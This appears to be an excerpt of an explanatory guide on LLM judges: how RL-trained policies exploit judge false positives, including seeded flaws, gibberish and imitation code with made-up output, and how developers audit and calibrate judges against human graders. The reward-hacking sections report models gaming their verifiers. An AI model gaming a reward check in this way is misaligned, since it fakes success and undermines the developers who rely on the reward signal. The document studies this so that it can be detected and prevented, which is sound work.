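To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues added examples of it to a judge's training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, and labeled that sentence as a wrong answer. A typical first sentence restates what the question asks for. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

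The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Graded and truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

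Ordinary judge training removed most of the error. The truncated answers removed most of the rest, with almost no loss of agreement with people.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that these tests used fixed responses. It also describes a similar repair that other researchers tested in reinforcement learning. The repair prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

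### Errors that a policy can't learn to trigger

A high error rate doesn't always do much harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of responses. When they reversed 20% of groups, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the score from normal training, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be as large as about 3 points.

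Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the learning signal is on average 1 − 2p times its normal size. At p = 0.2, it is 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The policy can't exploit random errors because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

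Errors that depend on the response are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, the model added it and still solved most problems, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model started writing imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

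An error can also be repeatable but too narrow to spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a small model was trained on Python tasks whose few tests let some wrong programs pass. These programs earned reward throughout training, but their share didn't grow over 400 steps, and the model ended only 0.2 points behind one trained with stricter tests. They probably failed to spread because each wrong program passes only its own task's tests, so learning it earns no reward on other tasks, whereas a nearly empty answer that fools a judge works on almost any problem.

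### Exposure

Even a flaw that works everywhere does nothing if the policy never stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a November study from Columbia University, combine the two conditions in one number:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the flaw, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts a response with that flaw. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded responses with the flaw per training step.

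Suppose a run samples 256 responses per step. Flaw A appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1. Flaw B appears in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 1.2. The policy should exploit flaw A first, even though the judge accepts flaw B at a higher rate.

### Thirty-six training runs

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with seven different judges, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty or nonsensical answer.

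Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained any of these flaws, too few for exploitation to be likely in a short run. The researchers therefore seeded the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the proportions so that each flaw made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This separates the policy's propensity to write a flaw from the false-positive rate, which depends only on the judge.

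The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps, and three of them used an unseeded policy. Each check measured the share of test responses that contained a given flaw, were wrong, and passed the judge. The flaw counted as exploited if that share rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it was highest on neither of those two measures.

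Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy exploits a flaw at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. A developer who knows only the judge's false-positive rates can rule out most flaws as likely targets.

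Exploitation also began sooner for flaws with higher exposure, at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, or around step 90 for flaw A.

Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. In six, they seeded only two flaws, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either the false-positive rate or the propensity. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six, though exploitation began after about two thirds of the predicted number of steps. In the other four, a rule blocked one flaw, as a developer's patch might. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Blocking the flaw that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy exploited another flaw instead.

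### The more accurate of two related judges

Whether the policy finds a judge's errors during training helps explain an odd result from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model to check math answers, which made it more accurate. When they used the fine-tuned model in training, the policy began to exploit it at around step 450 with single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. The policy didn't exploit the original model, although that model also accepted many nonsensical answers in separate tests. They suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original model's weaknesses.

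Lyu and colleagues ran both judges with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the seeded flaws on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Because the policies started with the same propensity to produce these flaws, the fine-tuned judge had a much higher exposure.

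Fine-tuning made this judge better at grading ordinary answers but worse at grading empty ones, while Zhao and colleagues' training improved grading of both. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on the training examples.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The policy originally solved the hard ones about 17% of the time and the easy ones about 76% of the time. Exploitation happened only on the hard problems, and even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread on the easy ones.

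The reason lies in how GRPO compares the responses in a group. If a share q of a group of eight earns the reward, each rewarded response gets an advantage of:

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one of the eight that the judge accepts. Then q is 1/8 and its advantage is about 2.5. (The earlier figure of 2.65 for a lone high score comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5.

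To be exploited, a flaw must also earn more reward than the policy's ordinary responses. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. A flaw that they accept 61% of the time therefore scores far above average on hard problems but slightly below average on easy ones, where training would weakly discourage it. Replacing the false-positive rate with the gap between the flaw's acceptance rate and the average, scaled by the spread of rewards, predicted exploitation a little better than exposure did.

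The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But the result fits the earlier finding that judge rewards are riskiest on tasks the policy usually fails.

### Limits of the evidence

The study tests a simple idea carefully, but it used only one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, math problems with whole-number answers, and flaws that were already known. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three seeded policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

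The study's biggest limitation is the seeding. None of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation, so the study doesn't show that exposure predicts which flaws a policy finds by itself. Policies did find flaws without seeding in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

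Newer judges may also have fewer flaws to exploit. Of the 14 seeded answers, Qwen3.6-35B accepted one on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the rest. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each answer on at most 1.5% of problems, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train with it because the highest possible exposure was so low.

### Auditing a judge and a policy before training

A developer could use exposure to check a judge and a policy before paying for a long run:

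1. List candidate flaws, from published research and from earlier runs that went wrong.
2. Give each one to the judge as the answer to several hundred problems, using the same prompt and settings as in training. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems. The exact wording matters, because answers of the same kind can have very different false-positive rates.
3. Sample a few thousand responses from the starting policy on the training problems and count how often each flaw appears.
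4. Calculate each flaw's exposure, and check how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses. A low acceptance rate makes any flaw more dangerous.
5. Retrain or replace the judge if an exposure is too high, then repeat the audit, since another flaw may now be the easiest to exploit.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each policy and problem set, about 5% of the number generated in one training run. If a flaw never appears in those 4,000 responses, its exposure is very likely below 0.2. No flaw with an exposure below 1.9 spread in the main runs, but that threshold may not apply to other policies or longer runs.

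The training setup matters too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied models that learned to cheat on coding problems, and found that a model that cheated more often before training didn't always come to rely on cheating sooner. Sampling more responses per problem made models rely on cheating sooner, as the exposure formula would suggest. So did moving from easy problems to hard ones, perhaps because honest solutions become rarer later in the run. The paper's simulator, trained on ten runs of a small model, predicted when cheating would become dominant in a larger one, with a typical error of 11%. Using the simulator takes more work than an exposure audit, but it can compare training plans.

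### Later takeovers

An audit of the starting policy predicts which flaw will spread first, but another flaw can replace it later. This happened in three of the six runs with two seeded flaws. In those three runs, the second flaw began to spread rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

Suppose flaw A, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, appears in nearly every response. The average acceptance rate in a group is then about 61%, so flaw A no longer gives a response an advantage. Flaw B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, now does better than average, and training reinforces it if the policy still produces it occasionally. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the second flaw, and the first stayed in place. How often the policy produces a flaw matters most at the start, while the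 judge's false-positive rate matters more as training goes on. In all six of the study's runs where a later flaw took over, the judge accepted that flaw more often than the first.

Repeating the audit on saved copies of the policy during training could catch some flaws taking over, but only flaws on the list. The audit would probably have missed the invented usage policies in the Meta and Yale experiment, because nobody would have thought to list them.

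The training data alone can't reveal these flaws either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this by comparing a case where every response the judge accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. The judge gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same records, and no monitor that relies only on those records can tell the cases apart. To find new flaws, a developer has to check a sample of accepted responses against a source other than the judge.

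## Checking a judge against human graders and correcting its scores

Before relying on a judge, a developer can have people grade a sample of the responses it has scored and compare their grades with the judge's. The comparison shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, and the developer can use it to correct the judge's scores on responses that no person has graded.

### Hit rate, false-positive rate and agreement beyond chance

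*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends starting with 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. Overall agreement with those ratings can be misleading, though. If people mark 90 of 100 responses as good and 10 as bad, a judge that passes all the good ones and 8 of the bad ones agrees with people 92% of the time but catches only two bad responses.

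The problem shows up when good and bad responses are counted separately. The judge passes 100% of the good responses (its hit rate) but also 80% of the bad ones (its false-positive rate, or FPR). This kind of leniency is common. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, found that 14 models recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were weak at catching invalid feedback. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail, instead of accuracy.

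Cohen's kappa gives a single figure for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, people pass 90% of responses and the judge passes 98%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree 88.4% of the time (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.31, which is much less impressive than the 92% agreement. Kappa also depends on how many responses are bad. On a sample that is half bad, a judge with the same hit rate and FPR would have a kappa of 0.20, so a developer should report the hit rate and FPR along with kappa.

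*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommended chance-corrected measures in October 2026 because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test responses are good.

A sample of 40 responses is enough to find obvious problems but not to measure the FPR. If 10 of the 40 are bad and the judge passes three of them, the estimated FPR is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Adding bad responses to the sample narrows the interval, as long as the developer doesn't take them from the judge's rejections, because the judge's FPR on those would be zero.

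### Tuning and testing on the same sample

Developers usually adjust a judge's prompt until its verdicts match those of human graders on a set of examples. The final agreement on those examples overstates how well the judge will match human graders on others, because some of the adjustments fit quirks of the sample.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the reference score on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54, which included those 15, the same prompt matched only 28 (51.9%). If the judge matched the same 12 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

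Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus, but a model calibrated to their scores labeled the other 39. Fifteen cases are also too few for a reliable estimate, since even without any tuning, a score of 12 out of 15 would have a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%.

The 51.9% may be slightly too high, because it was the best result from six versions that Wahi tried on the same 54 directories. Four rewrites of the rubric did no better than the original prompt's 25 matches. The sixth version had the judge write its reasons before its score, and matches rose from 23 to 28.

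The usual remedy is to split the human labels, tune the judge on one part, and test it once on the other. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* likewise ends with a test on new inputs. If the developer changes the prompt after seeing the test result, the next test needs new labels.

### Correcting a pass rate

With the hit rate and FPR, a developer can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the share of responses that are really good. The judge passes those at the hit rate and the rest at the FPR, so the earlier formula for a judge's acceptance rate can be written as:

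observed pass rate = FPR + θ · (hit rate − FPR)

Solving for θ gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (hit rate − FPR)

The table applies it to two systems graded by the same judge.

| System | Observed pass rate | Hit rate | FPR | Calculation | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.70 − 0.3) / 0.6 | 67% |
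| B | 72% | 0.9 | 0.5 | (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.4 | 55% |

System A is 12 points better than System B, but the judge scores B slightly higher. The judge accepts more of B's bad responses, perhaps because B is related to the judge model or because its mistakes are confidently worded and well formatted.

The correction works only if people label responses from each system separately. If the developer used an average FPR of 0.4 for both, the corrected rates would be 60% for A and 64% for B, and the ranking would still be wrong. The correction also magnifies errors when the hit rate and FPR are close. With a hit rate of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

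A judge weaker than the models it grades can completely reverse their ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Suppose the judge correctly answers 80 of 100 questions, model X answers those and 5 more correctly, and model Y answers those and 10 more correctly. Graded against the judge's answers, X scores 95 because it agrees with the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong. Y is the better model but scores 90, because it shares only 10 wrong answers with the judge.

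High agreement doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, a model's measured pass rate can still be 10 points too high or too low, so the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their pass rates differ by more than 20 points. For two models 2 points apart, that guarantee requires the judge to be right more than 99% of the time on both.

Correcting for known error rates can work well. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* modeled each judge's error rates using five datasets with human labels. This reduced the largest error in the estimated scores to 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

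### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge scores without estimating the hit rate or FPR. It takes the judge's average score on the unlabeled responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labeled ones:

estimate = judge's average on unlabeled responses + average of (human score − judge score) on labeled responses

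Suppose a judge passes 72% of 10,000 unlabeled responses. On another 200 responses, chosen at random, human graders pass 57% and the judge passes 74%. The correction is 57 − 74 = −17 points, so the estimated pass rate is 72 − 17 = 55%. The human labels alone would give 57%, but the judge's higher pass rate on those 200 responses suggests that they were slightly better than average.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples. Its variance depends mainly on how much the difference between the human and judge scores varies, so a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge would. For system B, the difference has a variance of 0.251, compared with 0.248 for the human scores alone, so the judge's scores add a little noise.

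A weighted version fixes this by relying less on the judge when its scores are less informative. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With unlimited judge scores, the weighted version is as precise as using human labels alone, with this many times more of them:

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ². In the two-system example, the reduction is 38% for A and 20% for B.

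### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted version with the same data. They also show that if a judge is no better than the model it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many responses it grades.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The human score and the judge's score are each pass or fail.
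- People label a sample chosen uniformly at random.
- The method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes in grading them. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are false. Its ρ² is 0.44, which means it reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%. A judge that passes all 1,000 answers is equally accurate but doesn't reduce the number at all. As wrong answers become rarer, the largest possible reduction from a judge that is only as accurate as the model approaches half but never exceeds it.

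In practice, the savings are often smaller. When GPT-4 judged models on MT-Bench, τ sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On MMLU, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised τ, but τ stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and model that meet its conditions.

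The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum τ for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4, which would save up to 75% of the labels. A strong judge can also save more when it grades a small, cheap model. The theorem is most restrictive for a new model that may be better than any available judge, and human labels are also hardest to get for such a model.

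### Accepting some bias and choosing what to label

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth when there are few human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (April 2026) accept a little bias in exchange for less random variation. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the combination of failure rate and judge error rates that makes all the observed human and judge labels most probable.

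The constraint keeps the judge's error rates within a plausible range set by the human labels. If the judge caught 18 of 20 failures in the human-labeled sample, the method would allow only catch rates between about 78% and 94%. The range narrows as people label more responses. The range is a 75% interval, so it will sometimes exclude the true rate, which causes the bias.

The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Because the measure squares each error, even a 30% reduction makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. The limit on savings doesn't formally apply to this method, since it is biased, but these results don't suggest that accepting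 bias would eliminate most human labeling.

Another approach is to choose more carefully which responses people label. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, a Stanford paper from June, use this to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human ones:

1. Have the judge and several other models score every response.
2. Measure how closely the judge agrees with the other models on the full set.
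3. Draw 20 random samples of the size that people can afford to label.
4. Have people label the sample on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the full set.

Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with labeling a random sample. A developer could reach the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels, which in one medical case saved $1,041.67. The method assumes that a sample typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement with people. If all the models overrate the same kind of response, step 4 can't detect the error.

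When the only question is whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) collects human labels only for cases where the two versions disagree. If they agree on 90% of cases, people need to label at most the other 10%. A judge can help choose which of those to label, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being chosen. Using a judge this way is safer than using it to supply the scores, because a biased judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the conclusion.

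### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to find failures that its staff should fix. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the company's analysts. In six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed 6% of those failures.

When failures are rare, most of a judge's flags are false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is a failure, and a judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of good responses, its precision (the share of its flags that are real failures) is only about 9%.

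MagicSchool made three changes to 21 of its judges:

- Most judges grade a response up to five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most responses still need only one run.
- Softer rubrics reserve a failure for clear or pervasive problems. The old sycophancy rubric flagged any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together, which caught warm but specific feedback on students' work. The count alone is no longer enough.
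- Each judge uses the model that did best on its particular task.

On 2,482 invented test cases, the new judges raised 88 flags, down from 4,002, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team also wrote 570 severe failures to check that the new judges had not become too lenient, and the judges caught all of them.

The improvement in precision is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain. The original flags were checked partly by fixed rules, while people checked all the later ones. This difference may explain part of the increase in confirmed failures, from 24 to 43 on the same test cases. The team chose the settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones. The team also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell how much the repeated runs contributed.

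The results on severe cases don't measure how many moderate failures the judges now miss, and requiring every run to flag a failure probably increases that number. If a judge recognizes a borderline failure 90% of the time, independently on each run, all five runs will flag it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because a separate system handles urgent alerts, and they say the unanimity rule would be unsuitable for that system.

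Five other judges never became precise enough to use. They had to check long lists of instructions that differed from one conversation to the next, and the team now thinks building a separate judge for each important instruction would be better. This fits the earlier finding that judges overlook violations when they check many rules at once.

A judge also needs rechecking whenever its model changes. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become worse. Hit rates and FPRs measured before an upgrade can't be used to correct scores given after it.

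Google's October guidance, as Lagonsin reports, recommends repeated runs to check the rubric, which may be too ambiguous if a judge's score for the same response varies a lot. Google also recommends giving each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and comparing at least two models. A judge can score consistently and still be wrong every time, so repeated runs don't replace comparison with human graders.

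Using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes. DataRobot's *Judging judges* found that a majority vote of three or five models was no more accurate than one judge. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to panel members whose verdicts are highly correlated. Without human labels, though, high correlation can also mean that the judges are all correct.

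### When human graders disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, so wrong labels distort their results, just as they distort benchmark scores. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are good, and a human grader mislabels 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones at random. The grader marks 26 responses as bad, of which 8 are actually good. A perfect judge passes those 8, so its measured FPR is 31%. Correcting the judge's pass rate with the measured rates changes it from 80%, the true value, to 74%, the human grader's pass rate.

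A developer should therefore measure how often human graders agree by having at least two people independently grade some of the same responses. If the graders disagree much more than expected, the developer should find out why.

Some disagreements come from vague instructions. DataRobot labeled 807 examples by hand, debated the difficult cases, and wrote the decisions into its grading rules. Asking about one quality at a time can also help, since Cao and colleagues found that people agree much more often on single qualities than on which response is better overall. A coarser scale can help too. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but distinguished only three levels of quality when compared with human scores, so the project used a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

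Other disagreements remain after the rules are clear, because people want different things. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests choosing one principal domain expert and refining the judge until its verdicts match that person's closely enough. This gives a consistent standard and suits a product with a clear owner, such as a tool for one hospital's doctors. But the judge reflects only that person's preferences, and a second expert might reject many of the responses it passes.

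For a product with a broad audience, it is better to keep every grader's vote. If six of ten people prefer response A, recording A as the correct answer hides that four disagreed. The developer can instead compare the judge with each grader and check whether it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another. On responses where people are evenly split, a judge's choice is weak evidence of its accuracy, and the developer can report those cases separately.

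The choice of graders also affects comparisons over time. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models on executive decisions, warns that another group of graders would give different scores and that the original experts may not be available when new models appear. If each new group regraded some old responses, a developer could tell whether scores changed because of the graders or the models.
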